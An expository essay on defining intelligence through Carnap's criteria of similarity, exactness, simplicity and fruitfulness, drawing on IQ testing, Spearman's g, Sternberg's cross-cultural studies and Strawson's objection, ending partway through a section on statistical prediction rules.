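# Ordinary usage and scientific usefulness as criteria for defining intelligence

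## Why intelligence is hard to define, and what Carnap meant by explication

Most people use the word "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, understand, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have measured something they call intelligence since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test (Urbina and Dillon, 2024, *Intelligence*). Computer scientists now apply the word to machines as well. Neither field has a standard definition. Someone who proposes one can argue that it fits what people already mean by "intelligent", or that it gives science a concept it can use in laws and predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) required both of a good definition and called these requirements similarity and fruitfulness. They can favour different definitions, and much of the long argument about intelligence is over how much weight each deserves.

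### The experts' answers

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators under the title *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Edward Thorndike of Columbia University defined intellect as the power to give "good responses", judged by truth or fact. Lewis Terman of Stanford equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Stephen Colvin defined it as the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Louis Thurstone defined it as the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction while it is still unfinished and change it in light of something imagined.

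These answers may be less opposed than they look. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing* treats them as largely supplementary, because each writer picked out a different side of the same behaviour. That seems right for typical cases, since a child who learns fast usually also reasons well and copes with new situations. But the definitions disagree about less typical cases. Colvin counted animals that learn only by trial and error as intelligent, which a definition based on abstract thinking would rule out. He did not count instinctive behaviour in ants and bees as intelligent, however well adapted it was. Thurstone included the will to carry a plan through in intelligence "as judged in every-day life". Thorndike classed determination and persistence as qualities bordering on intelligence, though he thought it a waste of time to draw the line sharply.

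Thorndike also had an explanation for the difficulty. He guessed that if people sorted human behaviour by whether it was primarily a matter of intellect, character, skill or temperament, they would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but that they might rarely agree if they had to make the division absolute. If he was right, "intellect" is like many familiar words in having clear central cases but no sharp boundary.

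Experts still disagreed in later surveys. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected definitions from twenty-four of them and needed fifty-five categories or combinations of categories to sort the answers. Urbina and Dillon suspect that opinions had diverged further by then. The largest collection is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It has seventy-one entries: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter argue that many entries express the same idea in different words, and that most concern an agent's success in reaching goals across varied environments. Some entries do not fit that summary, such as the psychologist Arthur Jensen's "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", which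 mentions neither goals nor environments. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes another account, which defines intelligence in terms of generating new things from given ones and treats Legg and Hutter's own definition as a special case.

### Reports, stipulations and explications

Intelligence is hard to define partly because people often offer definitions for different purposes. The *Definitions* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) distinguishes these purposes. A dictionary definition reports usage and gives a reader enough to understand the word, which two dictionaries can do equally well with different wording. The *American Heritage Dictionary*, for example, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". Evidence that English speakers use the word differently would count against this definition.

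A stipulation can give a word any meaning. The encyclopedia's example is the invented word "raimex", which it defines as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. A psychologist could likewise stipulate that "intelligence" means reaction time. This would not be an error, but nobody would learn anything from it about what they had been calling intelligence.

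An explication keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest, for a purpose. The set-theoretic definition of an ordered pair is an example. Order matters in an ordered pair, such as a map reference, where (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different places. A set ignores order, so {2, 5} and {5, 2} are the same set. Set theorists who want to build everything out of sets therefore define the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The pair (2, 5) becomes {{2}, {2, 5}} and (5, 2) becomes {{5}, {2, 5}}, which are different sets. In general, two pairs defined this way are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match, and mathematicians need nothing more from ordered pairs. The definition also makes the number 2 a member of a member of the pair (2, 5). No one ever meant that by "pair", but it does no harm because the definition preserves the function that mattered.

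Astronomers similarly redefined "planet" in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Explication*, new discoveries had left them unsure which bodies to call planets. The International Astronomical Union then defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition preserved most of the old usage, since eight of the nine accepted planets met it, but it excluded Pluto.

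### Carnap's two steps

The standard account of explication comes from the first chapter of Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Before defining "probability", he asked what such a definition has to achieve. The task, he wrote, is to transform a more or less inexact concept into an exact one or, better, to replace the first by the second. He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. Here the explicandum is the everyday concept of intelligence, and each proposed exact definition is a candidate explicatum.

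The first step is to clarify the explicandum. Carnap saw that people are tempted to skip this step because the explicandum cannot yet be stated exactly, and he thought philosophers did so constantly. They ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and begin answering before anyone has settled which use of the word they mean. Speakers can clarify this informally by giving examples of uses they intend and uses they exclude. They might explain that they mean "salt" as the stuff in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts, or "true" as said of a statement or a report, not as in "a true friend". Carnap considered a speaker's meaning clear enough for practical purposes if a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would interpret the word in most simple, ordinary cases.

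By that test, the 1921 contributors had not finished the first step. Someone who knew only Terman's definition could not have predicted that Colvin would call an animal intelligent if it learns by trial and error. So the contributors disagreed partly about which concept to make exact, a question that test data could not have settled.

The second step is to specify the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use, usually a definition. The explicatum for kitchen salt is sodium chloride. For "true", Carnap pointed to the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages. Carnap held that a good explicatum meets four requirements to a sufficient degree. It is similar to the explicandum, so that one can use it in most cases where people have used the old concept. It is exact, and it is fruitful, meaning that it helps to formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws.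 It is also as simple as the other three requirements allow.

### Exactness and simplicity

Carnap's criterion of exactness requires rules of use in a form that ties the new concept into a connected system of other scientific concepts. "Sodium chloride" is exact largely because "sodium" and "chloride" already have their places in chemistry. Fredrik Österblom, in a doctoral thesis on explication, reports an analysis by the philosopher Georg Brun that distinguishes five aspects of exactness. The rules should be explicit and unambiguous, and they should not lead to contradictions. The new concept should be no vaguer than the old one. The fifth aspect is the finer discrimination that numbers allow. For example, a thermometer can show that one room is 0.1 °C warmer than another when a person feels no difference.

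Explication does not require symbols or formal logic. In a later reply to critics, Carnap wrote that an explicatum may belong to ordinary language, "although perhaps to a more exact part of it", and gave everyday number words as an example. How far to formalize a concept is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement on Carnap's *Methodology* stresses, and depends on what is useful in each case.

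Numerical exactness matters most for intelligence. Carnap distinguished classificatory concepts (warm), comparative ones (warmer) and quantitative ones (temperature), and he thought science tends to move from the first towards the last. He listed "I.Q." as a quantitative concept, and in a 1945 paper he had already named IQ as a scientific explication of "higher intelligence", alongside temperature as an explication of "warmer". A concept can also be made exact without measurement. Brun (2016) gives the example of hardness, which mineralogists explicate with scratch tests. The harder mineral scratches the softer, so minerals can be ordered exactly without any quantity of hardness.

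Carnap measured simplicity in two ways, by the form of the definition and by the form of the laws that connect the concept with others. He ranked it last among his requirements because scientists introduce many complicated concepts that turn out to be very useful. For example, "body that orbits the Sun" is a simpler definition of a planet than the astronomers' three conditions, and just as exact, but it would make every asteroid a planet. If simplicity could override the other requirements, this definition would win just because it is shorter. In Carnap's scheme, simplicity serves to break ties. Suppose that two ways of scoring an intelligence test agree equally well with ordinary judgement and predict school results equally well, but one adds up the right answers while the other gives every question its own weight. The plain sum is then the better explicatum, though if the weighted score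 predicted noticeably better, its complexity would not be a reason to reject it.

Carnap contrasted problems of explication with exact questions such as "What is the product of 3 and 5?", which have exact answers. An explication must give an exact solution to a problem that starts from something inexact. Asking whether the solution is right or wrong therefore "makes no good sense", because there is nothing definite to compare it with. We can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival. Two explications of one concept may both be kept, each for its own purpose. The choice is still not a matter of taste, since it is a question of fact whether a proposed definition of intelligence fits the way people talk, and whether it appears in any laws. But no fact settles how much fit with ordinary usage to give up for scientific usefulness, or the reverse.

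### IQ scores, correlation and the general factor

The main candidate for an exact concept of human intelligence comes from tests, and judging it requires three ideas from statistics. Mülberger (2020), in *Biographies of a Scientific Subject*, describes an intelligence test as a series of exercises that may call on language, memory or abstract reasoning. The raw result is a number of points, which means little by itself because 48 points may be a high score on one test and a low score on another.

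The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a person's mental age divided by their actual age, times a hundred. An eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old had a mental age of ten, and so an IQ of 125. This ratio does not work for adults, because scores stop rising in adolescence. The psychologist Edwin Boring, who argued in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that intelligence is what the tests test, put the average adult's mental age at about fourteen, which would give an average twenty-eight-year-old an IQ of 50. In 1921, Thurstone had already suggested comparing eight-year-olds with other eight-year-olds instead, and stating how far each child was from their average.

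Modern IQ scores follow that idea. They express distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Testers set the average of a reference population at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. If the average on a test is 40 right answers and the standard deviation is 8, a person with 48 right answers is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of people. The score gives a position relative to other people, not an amount, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of anything as someone with an IQ of 70.

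A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a vocabulary test and, in the same order, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 on an arithmetic test. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and the correlation is 0.8. It would be 1 if the two lists were identical and −1 if one were the exact reverse of the other. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one score doesn't help to estimate the other by a straight-line rule. Thorndike used correlation in 1921 to argue that intelligence is partly specialised. He observed that the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and that the correlation between different kinds of task never reaches 1.00.

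Scores on different mental tests correlate positively with one another, usually well above zero, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one factor common to all the tests, which he later named *g*, produces these correlations, and that each test also draws on a specific ability of its own. If *g* is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with *g*.

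| | Vocabulary (0.9) | Arithmetic (0.8) | Puzzles (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (0.8) | 0.72 | | |
| Puzzles (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Memory (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Four numbers can reproduce the six correlations among four tests, and ten numbers could reproduce the forty-five among ten tests. Real data never fit this neatly, and by 1927 Spearman had added intermediate factors for groups of similar tests. We also can't tell from the arithmetic what *g* is. Colvin accepted that abilities correlate positively but denied that general intelligence is a single thing. He considered it an average of many different factors.

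An IQ score is thus far more exact than the everyday word "intelligence", but it does not measure everything the word covers. Thorndike thought that a twelve-year-old boy's combined test score would predict rather accurately how well he would do at book-learning, less accurately how he would think about a machine he tends or crops he grows, and perhaps less accurately still how he would deal with people and their passions. Ordinary speakers call all of these intelligence. In *Working Definition*, the AI researcher Pei Wang applies Carnap's four requirements to his own field and finds that they often conflict: an exact and simple definition tends to depart from the everyday meaning, while a theory that keeps that meaning becomes too uncertain to be fruitful. Wang recommends compromise, but this leaves open which definition to choose when the one closest to ordinary usage is not the one most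 useful to science.

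## What similarity to the explicandum requires

Carnap wanted an explicatum to be usable in most cases where people have used the explicandum, but he added that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted". He also rejected the stricter demand that an explicatum stay as close to the explicandum as the explicandum's vagueness allows, because scientists often have good reasons to depart further. Similarity is therefore a weak requirement, but it can't be dropped. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) point out that someone who offers an explicatum must be able to justify calling it an explicatum of this concept and not of some other. Without that justification, the definition would be a mere stipulation, like defining "intelligence" as reaction time.

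### Fish and Piscis

Carnap illustrated the requirement with an example from zoology. He took the everyday concept Fish to mean, roughly, an animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a concept he named Piscis, which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Whales and dolphins fall under Fish but not under Piscis. According to Carnap, zoologists made the change because animals that meet the narrower definition have far more other properties in common than animals that live in water, so Piscis allows more generalizations. The example is rather dated, as Justus (2011) notes in *Carnap on concept determination*, since biologists now exclude mammals mainly because of their ancestry.

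Carnap wrote of Fish and Piscis that "they do not even approximately coincide". If so, it is hard to see how Piscis could be used in most cases where people had used Fish, and he seems to praise an explicatum that fails his own requirement. The difficulty is easy to overlook. Dutilh Novaes and Reck quote the remark, but elsewhere in the same paper they cite Fish and Piscis as a pair that roughly coincides.

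The size of the mismatch between "fish" and Piscis depends on whether we count kinds of animal or occasions on which people use the word. The mismatch in kinds is large, because "animal that lives in water" also includes whales, crabs, squid and jellyfish. The mismatch in use may be small. Suppose a fishmonger says "fish" a hundred times in a day and means cod, herring or trout ninety-seven times. Piscis could have replaced "fish" each of those ninety-seven times. So two concepts can cover very different things and still be interchangeable in most conversation.

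Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, reads the requirement differently. He thinks the word "most" is misleading because Carnap cared about whether the explicatum can be used in the relevant cases, not how many there are. On this reading, Piscis has to work for zoologists, and fishmongers can keep using Fish.

### Overlap, structure and purpose

The obvious way to check similarity is to compare the two concepts' extensions, the sets of things they apply to. An explicatum can go wrong by applying to things the explicandum doesn't, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck call overgeneration, or by leaving out things the explicandum applies to, which they call undergeneration. Piscis undergenerates because it leaves out whales. "Animal that can swim" would overgenerate as a definition of fish because it includes dogs.

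Philosophers disagree about how far an explicatum may depart from the explicandum. In 1968 Hanna proposed that an explicatum may settle borderline cases but must agree with the explicandum in every clear one. Piscis, which excludes whales, would fail that standard because whales were once clear cases of fish. Carnap explicitly allowed an explicatum to change clear cases too. He once wrote that an explicatum that is too narrow is much less objectionable than one that is too wide, but he also accepted wider explicata, such as a concept of velocity that gives a stationary object a velocity of zero. Brun concludes that no general rule is available.

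Some explications can be good without picking out anything the original term did. Ernst Zermelo defined the number two as {{∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members, and John von Neumann defined it as {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so at least one definition must pick out something other than what people had meant by "two". Either definition still works for arithmetic.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a criterion that fits such examples, which he called extensional isomorphism. The new concepts must preserve the relations among the things that the old concepts covered, but they need not cover the same things. In geometry, we may define a point as a pair of intersecting lines or as a certain set of volumes, although nobody thinks that a point is either. Either definition need only preserve the relations among points, so that "to the left of" remains the converse of "to the right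 of" and every point still coincides with itself.

Goodman applied his criterion to whole systems of concepts because a single relation can keep its structure even when its ranking is reversed. Suppose that Ann is more intelligent than Ben, who is more intelligent than Cal, and that a careless tester scores them by counting wrong answers, so that Cal ranks highest and Ann lowest. The scores still form an order, and "less intelligent" is still the converse of "more intelligent". The mistake shows up only if the system contains another concept, such as "learns faster than". If Ann learns fastest and Cal slowest, the ranking by learning speed matches the correct ranking by intelligence but is the reverse of the tester's.

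Brun (2017) argues in *Conceptual re-engineering* that Carnap's single requirement covers two tasks. Scientists first adjust the extension of the everyday concept, for example from "fish" to "fish, not counting mammals". They then replace the adjusted concept with one from their own theory, such as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Brun expects the extensions to overlap in the adjustment, because otherwise the scientists would have changed the subject. He applies Goodman's criterion to the replacement. The criterion could not apply to the whole change, because it requires the old and new extensions to have equally many members, and there are more fish in the everyday sense than Pisces. Separating the two tasks helps distinguish the complaint that a definition leaves out things that belong from the complaint that the substitute doesn't behave like the original.

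By 1963, Carnap described similarity in terms of purpose, writing in a reply to critics that the explicatum is to serve the same purpose as the explicandum. De Benedetto (2023) likewise describes explication as replacing a concept that is inadequate for a task with one more adequate for it. Brun's example is the botanical concept of a berry, which excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. This concept would be a poor guide for a cook, but that is no objection to using it in botany.

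The purpose account is the easiest to abuse, because someone proposing a definition can pick whatever purpose it happens to serve. Brun's remedy is to specify, for each explication, which departures from the old use are acceptable.

### A test-based definition and four cases

Intelligence can be defined as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test, which is close to Boring's definition. We can apply this definition to a six-month-old infant, an adult who never learned to read but runs a farm well and gives neighbours good advice, a crow that makes hooked tools to reach food, and a program built only for matrix puzzles, in which the solver picks the figure that completes a grid. Whether each counts as intelligent depends on the test. The table compares a written test of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with a test of matrix puzzles alone. Its verdicts for ordinary usage are estimates,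 not survey results.

| Case | Ordinary verdict | Written test | Matrix puzzles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Too early to tell | No | No |
| Farmer who cannot read | Intelligent | No | Perhaps |
| Tool-making crow | Intelligent, for a bird | No | No |
| Puzzle program | Doubtful | No | Yes |

The written test is too narrow because it excludes the farmer and the crow. A puzzle test may include the farmer, but it also includes the program, which most people would probably hesitate to call intelligent if it can only solve puzzles. The infant is less of a problem because ordinary speakers have no firm view of its intelligence for a definition to contradict. Some would call the infant intelligent, meaning that it will grow up to be so, and the word "capacity" could cover that sense too.

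How far "capacity" extends beyond present performance also matters for the farmer. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, describes how he and his colleagues tested 358 schoolchildren in Tanzania, taught them for five to ten minutes the skills each test required, and tested them again. Their scores rose more than those of an uninstructed control group. The correlation between first and second scores was only about 0.3, against 0.8 in the control group, and the second scores better predicted other cognitive performance. So the first score was a poor guide to what these children could do, perhaps because they were not used to such tests. The farmer might do badly on the puzzles for the same reason.

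Hanna's standard rules out the written-test definition because the farmer is a clear case of intelligence. If we count occasions of use instead, the definition might pass, because in countries where nearly everyone goes to school, most talk of intelligence is about people who can read. But it would pass by leaving out the people for whom it works worst, which seems a good reason not to rely on counting.

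The definition also fails Goodman's criterion if we apply it to all four cases. The infant, the farmer and the crow all score zero on the written test, but ordinary speakers would rank the farmer above the infant, and above many people with good scores. Brun's division allows the tester to first narrow the explicandum to the intelligence of people with enough schooling to take the test, and then ask only whether the scores preserve the ranking among them. Leaving out the crow and the program matters little if the tester wanted a concept for humans anyway. Leaving out the farmer matters more, because nothing in the everyday concept suggests that it applies only to people who can read.

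On the purpose account, whether a definition is similar enough to the explicandum depends on who is using it. A school that wants to know which pupils need extra teaching can ignore crows, but not pupils who haven't learned to read, because the written test wouldn't distinguish a lack of schooling from a lack of ability. A zoologist comparing species would find neither test useful.

### What people mean by "intelligent"

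All these comparisons assume that we know how people use the word "intelligence". Linda Gottfredson notes in the *Encyclopedia of Sociology* that people thought of one another as differing in mental ability long before IQ tests existed, so the everyday concept doesn't come from testing. Psychologists have tried to find out what that concept includes.

The best-known attempt is Sternberg's *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), a report that he and three colleagues turned into a journal article the following year. They first asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours characteristic of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". Experts and laypeople then rated these behaviours, and the laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. In a final experiment, laypeople read descriptions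 of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

The researchers found that people have well-formed prototypes, or pictures of an ideal case, for each kind of intelligence and use them to judge themselves and others. Experts and laypeople had quite similar prototypes. People whose self-descriptions came closer to the ideal also tended to do better on the IQ test, and the relation was quite strong. In his 2002 review, Sternberg summarises the lay conception as having three factors: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Such factors show how people organise their idea of intelligence, not which abilities actually go together.

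Sternberg concludes that conventional tests measure only practical problem solving. This seems too strong, since many intelligence tests include vocabulary, and he used a vocabulary scale himself in Kenya. The tests more clearly leave out social competence. Even so, a test can rank people in much the same way as a concept does without measuring everything the concept includes, and the link with IQ scores suggests that this is partly the case here. The evidence is indirect because it rests on self-descriptions, and people who know that they are good at tests may describe themselves accordingly.

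Studies outside the United States make the explicandum harder to pin down. In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler, Prince and colleagues (2001) studied the Luo people of rural Kenya, who describe intelligence mainly with four words. Sternberg glosses *rieko* as knowledge and skills, *luoro* as respect, *winjo* as an understanding of how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* as initiative. Grigorenko and colleagues found that the four appear to form two groups, social-emotional competence and cognitive competence. Only *rieko* refers directly to knowledge-based skills, so translating "intelligence" with that word alone would make the Luo concept look much closer to what IQ tests measure than it is.

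In another Kenyan study that Sternberg describes, researchers tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used about once a week on themselves or others. The results did not correlate with scores on a matrix test, and they correlated negatively with vocabulary scores. The team's anthropologists thought that families who expected their children to farm taught them local skills, and that these children put less effort into school. The study shows that a test score can be a bad guide to a kind of competence that the villagers value. It doesn't prove that IQ tests rank the children wrongly by local standards, because knowing about medicines is only a small part of what the Luo words cover.

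In Taiwan, Yang and Sternberg (1997) found five factors in people's conceptions of intelligence: a general cognitive factor, interpersonal competence, intrapersonal competence, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. But Chen (1994) found only nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory in Chinese conceptions, which looks much more like the contents of a test. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities* (1998), suggest that the studies may have differed in their populations, methods or timing. Until someone explains the difference, we can't tell from either list what Chinese speakers mean by intelligence. Conceptions can also differ within one city, as Sternberg and a colleague found among 359 parents from different ethnic groups in San Jose, California.

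Sternberg (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, holds that people around the world share a core conception of intelligence, which includes cognitive and social-emotional competence, and that each culture adds its own views. A definition that covers only the cognitive part could still be a good explicatum, but its author should say that it leaves out something many people count as intelligence.

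### One explicandum or several

Carnap found that the word "probability" had two explicanda. One is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a detective says that the butler is probably guilty. The other is how often something happens in the long run, as when a gambler says that a die has a one-in-six probability of landing on six. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first applies to statements and the second to properties, and only the second is an empirical matter. Each needs its own explicatum, and a definition of one is no worse for failing to fit the other.

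Such ambiguities can be hard to notice. Carnap later admitted that parts of his own book had failed to separate two senses of "confirm". Evidence may confirm a hypothesis by making it probable, or only by making it more probable than before. A positive medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from one in a thousand to one in fifty confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense.

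"Intelligence" seems to have at least two explicanda. Sometimes we compare people with one another, as when a teacher calls one pupil more intelligent than another. At other times we ask what a kind of creature or machine can do at all, as when a zoologist calls crows intelligent without placing them on the IQ scale. If a test-based definition explicates only the comparison among people, the crow is no longer a counterexample, but the farmer still is, because people do compare the farmer with others.

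It is less clear that academic and everyday intelligence are separate explicanda. Sternberg and his colleagues found a prototype for each, but their participants could also give a single rating of intelligence to a fictitious person they had read about. This suggests one broad concept with several ingredients, which people weigh together. We should be careful about adding senses, because someone defending a bad definition could explain away any mismatch by saying that the critic had a different sense in mind. Carnap's first step offers some protection if the definer states the intended use before seeing which cases cause trouble.

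### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson accepted that scientists may replace everyday concepts for their own purposes, but he objected to using explication to answer philosophical questions about concepts that are also used outside science. In a 1963 essay, he compared this to offering a textbook on physiology to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. Scientific concepts, he argued, could not replace ordinary ones in "the drawing-room, the kitchen, the law courts and the novel". He thought that laying down exact rules for a new concept changed the subject, and he wanted philosophers to describe how people actually use the old one.

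Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday and scientific concepts lie on a continuum. He also thought that people often deceive themselves when they believe they know how to use a familiar word. Ordinary usage can lead to unanswerable questions and even contradictions, which a more exact concept can avoid while serving the same purpose. But he did not dismiss the study of ordinary usage. As Justus points out, this study belongs to the first step of explication, where it may clear up some confusions by itself.

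Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, argue that this does not meet the objection. They reply that a concept isn't defective just because philosophers can find a context in which it causes puzzles. They also criticise a defence by Patrick Maher, who argued that if an explicatum matches its explicandum well in other cases, the answer to the exact question is evidence about the original one. Schroeder and Preston object that if the two concepts differ considerably, a proof about one may not carry over to the other, and if they hardly differ, it is hard to see what using the explicatum gained.

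The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because two concepts can differ in some cases and agree in the one that matters. Temperature differs from felt warmth when someone has a fever, but a thermometer can still settle which of two rooms is warmer. Maher's inference is less reliable for intelligence, though. Suppose we want to know whether schooling makes people more intelligent, and we find that it raises their test scores. If scores usually agree with ordinary judgements, the higher scores are some evidence that it does. But schooling also gives pupils practice at test-like tasks, and the usual agreement doesn't rule out that this practice raises scores without making anyone better at the other things people call intelligent.

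Carnap's reply works well when a psychologist wants to know whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on another. The everyday concept is too inexact for that question, and using scores to answer it doesn't change the subject. The reply works less well for a parent who asks whether a child is intelligent and also wants to know about the child's good sense and dealings with other people. Psychologists also kept the old word for the new concept. Brun observes that most explications do this, and that it causes trouble only when the context doesn't show which concept a speaker means. When a newspaper reports that one group is "more intelligent" than another, the context often doesn't show this.

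Carnap noted that we have grown used to letting the scientific concept of temperature overrule the everyday concept of warmth whenever they disagree. A cool room can feel warm to someone who has just come in from the snow, and we trust the thermometer because we can explain the feeling. Intelligence tests have only some of that authority. If a teacher thinks a shy pupil is slow and the pupil gets a high score, many people would trust the score, since shyness explains the teacher's mistake. But if the farmer gets a low score on a written test, we can explain the score instead, and hardly anyone would conclude that the neighbours had been wrong.

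## What scientific fruitfulness requires

Carnap required an explicatum to be fruitful, meaning "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". These statements are theorems for a concept in logic or mathematics, but for a concept such as temperature or intelligence they are empirical laws, which observation can support or refute. Temperature appears in many such laws, which is partly why people trust a thermometer over their own skin. Carnap also wrote that a concept is more fruitful the more we can link it to other concepts on the basis of observed facts.

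The person who writes a definition only partly controls whether it is scientifically fruitful. Carnap argued that when zoologists replaced the concept Fish with Piscis, they changed a rule of language rather than correcting a false belief about whales, but that factual discoveries prompted the change. Similarly, a psychologist can define intelligence as reaction time but cannot decide whether reaction time correlates with memory, school results or anything else.

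### Warm, warmer and temperature

Carnap ranked his three kinds of concept by how useful they are for stating laws. Classificatory concepts (warm) only sort things into kinds, comparative ones (warmer) put them in order, and quantitative ones (temperature) assign numbers. Each step in this ranking allows more precise descriptions and, more importantly for Carnap, more comprehensive laws.

The words "warm" and "cold" let us say that a gas at constant pressure takes up more room when warm than when cold. "Warmer" lets us say that the gas expands whenever it gets warmer. Temperature lets us say how much it expands, because its volume is proportional to its temperature above absolute zero. A litre of air at 27 °C (about 300 degrees above absolute zero) grows to 1.1 litres at 57 °C (about 330 degrees above). A measurement of 1.2 litres would contradict the law of proportionality, but not the statement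 that the gas expands whenever it gets warmer.

Carnap also considered a definition of temperature closer to ordinary experience, under which two things have the same temperature whenever we feel no difference between them. He thought this possible but very inconvenient, since it would complicate both the measurements and the laws. A more serious problem is that it seems to give the same temperature to things that feel different. Suppose we can't feel differences of less than half a degree. A bath at 37.0 °C then feels the same as one at 37.4 °C, which feels the same as one at 37.8 °C, so the definition gives all three the same temperature, although we can feel the difference between the coolest and the warmest. If we added more baths to the chain, we would have to give a cold bath the same temperature as a scalding one.

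Comparative concepts can also leave gaps. Carnap observed that we can test whether Peter knows more physics than James, but that it is less clear how to compare Peter's knowledge of physics with James's knowledge of history. "More intelligent" seems to have similar gaps, for example when we compare a good mathematician with a good negotiator. A test that awards points for both skills will rank the two people anyway. Such a test makes the concept more exact but doesn't show that the ranking appears in any laws.

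### Exact concepts that led nowhere

Carnap warned that a quantitative concept can be exact and still useless. He wrote that psychologists had sometimes defined such a concept by describing tests exactly, hoping to find laws connecting the results with other quantities. When they found no such laws, they eventually dropped the concept as unfruitful. He gave no examples, but suppose we scored people by the number of words beginning with "s" that they can list in a minute, plus twice the number of press-ups they can do. Any two testers could agree on the score, but it would probably be useless.

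A comparative concept may still serve as an explicatum when a quantitative one proves unfruitful. Carnap imagined scientists who could define temperature by how far mercury expands but had found no important laws that contain temperature. They would then reject temperature and keep "warmer", defined by whether the mercury expands, as their only scientific concept of warmth. An intelligence test might likewise put people in a useful order even if no law involved the distances between their scores.

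### Laws, predictions, explanations and decisions

People call a concept fruitful because it appears in laws, helps them predict or explain things, or helps them decide what to do. Carnap's definition mentions only laws, but he didn't mean to leave out prediction and explanation. Österblom (2025) points out in *Broadening Explication* that Carnap believed every explanation needs at least one law. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1958) likewise held that explanation and prediction have the same logical character, because both use general laws to infer a fact from other facts. If metals expand when they get hotter, we can predict that a steel rail will lengthen in the sun, or explain why it did.

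A measure often predicts something without explaining it. Suppose a researcher finds that, in one primary school, children with bigger feet know more words. Shoe size then predicts vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and have had more time to learn words. But shoe size doesn't explain anyone's vocabulary, and the pattern isn't a general law, since we would hardly expect it to hold among adults. Knowing shoe sizes doesn't help the school either, because it already knows the children's ages.

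Other concepts are useful in other ways. The stress in the rocks along a fault helps explain an earthquake after it happens, but seismologists can't use it to predict the day of the next one. The legal concept of an adult determines who may sign a contract, although there is no psychological law that people change on their eighteenth birthday.

Carnap's demand for universal statements is also too strict for psychology if "universal" means "without exceptions". Österblom cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who notes that many kinds of interest to social scientists, such as ethnic and vocational groups, support few or no exceptionless generalizations but a great many that are probably true. The positive manifold is a regularity of this sort. It holds for groups of people, but plenty of individuals do well on one mental test and badly on another. If only exceptionless laws about individuals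 counted, IQ would be unfruitful, but so would nearly every other concept in psychology, and the criterion could not help us choose among them.

### What a reasoner can find out

Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that Carnap left fruitfulness underdeveloped. On their reading, an explicatum is fruitful if it gives us results that we could not get with the explicandum alone, or could get only with much more difficulty. Their main evidence comes from statistical prediction rules, which are simple formulas that combine a few pieces of information into a forecast. Researchers choose the weight of each piece so that the formula fits past cases.

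In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared such rules with the judgement of trained professionals. In a typical study, fourteen counsellors predicted students' grades at the end of their first year. They interviewed each student for forty-five minutes and could consult high-school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the high-school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than eleven of the counsellors. According to Dutilh Novaes and Reck, later research found that the rules beat human judgement in about 60% of cases and matched it in the other 40%.

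They also describe the Goldberg Rule, which uses a personality questionnaire to predict whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70% of cases, while experts are right in 55 to 67%. Another formula, by the economist Orley Ashenfelter, predicts the price of mature Bordeaux wines from summer temperatures, rain at harvest and rainfall in the previous winter. Dutilh Novaes and Reck say it is more than 90% accurate, which is hard to interpret because a price forecast isn't simply right or wrong.

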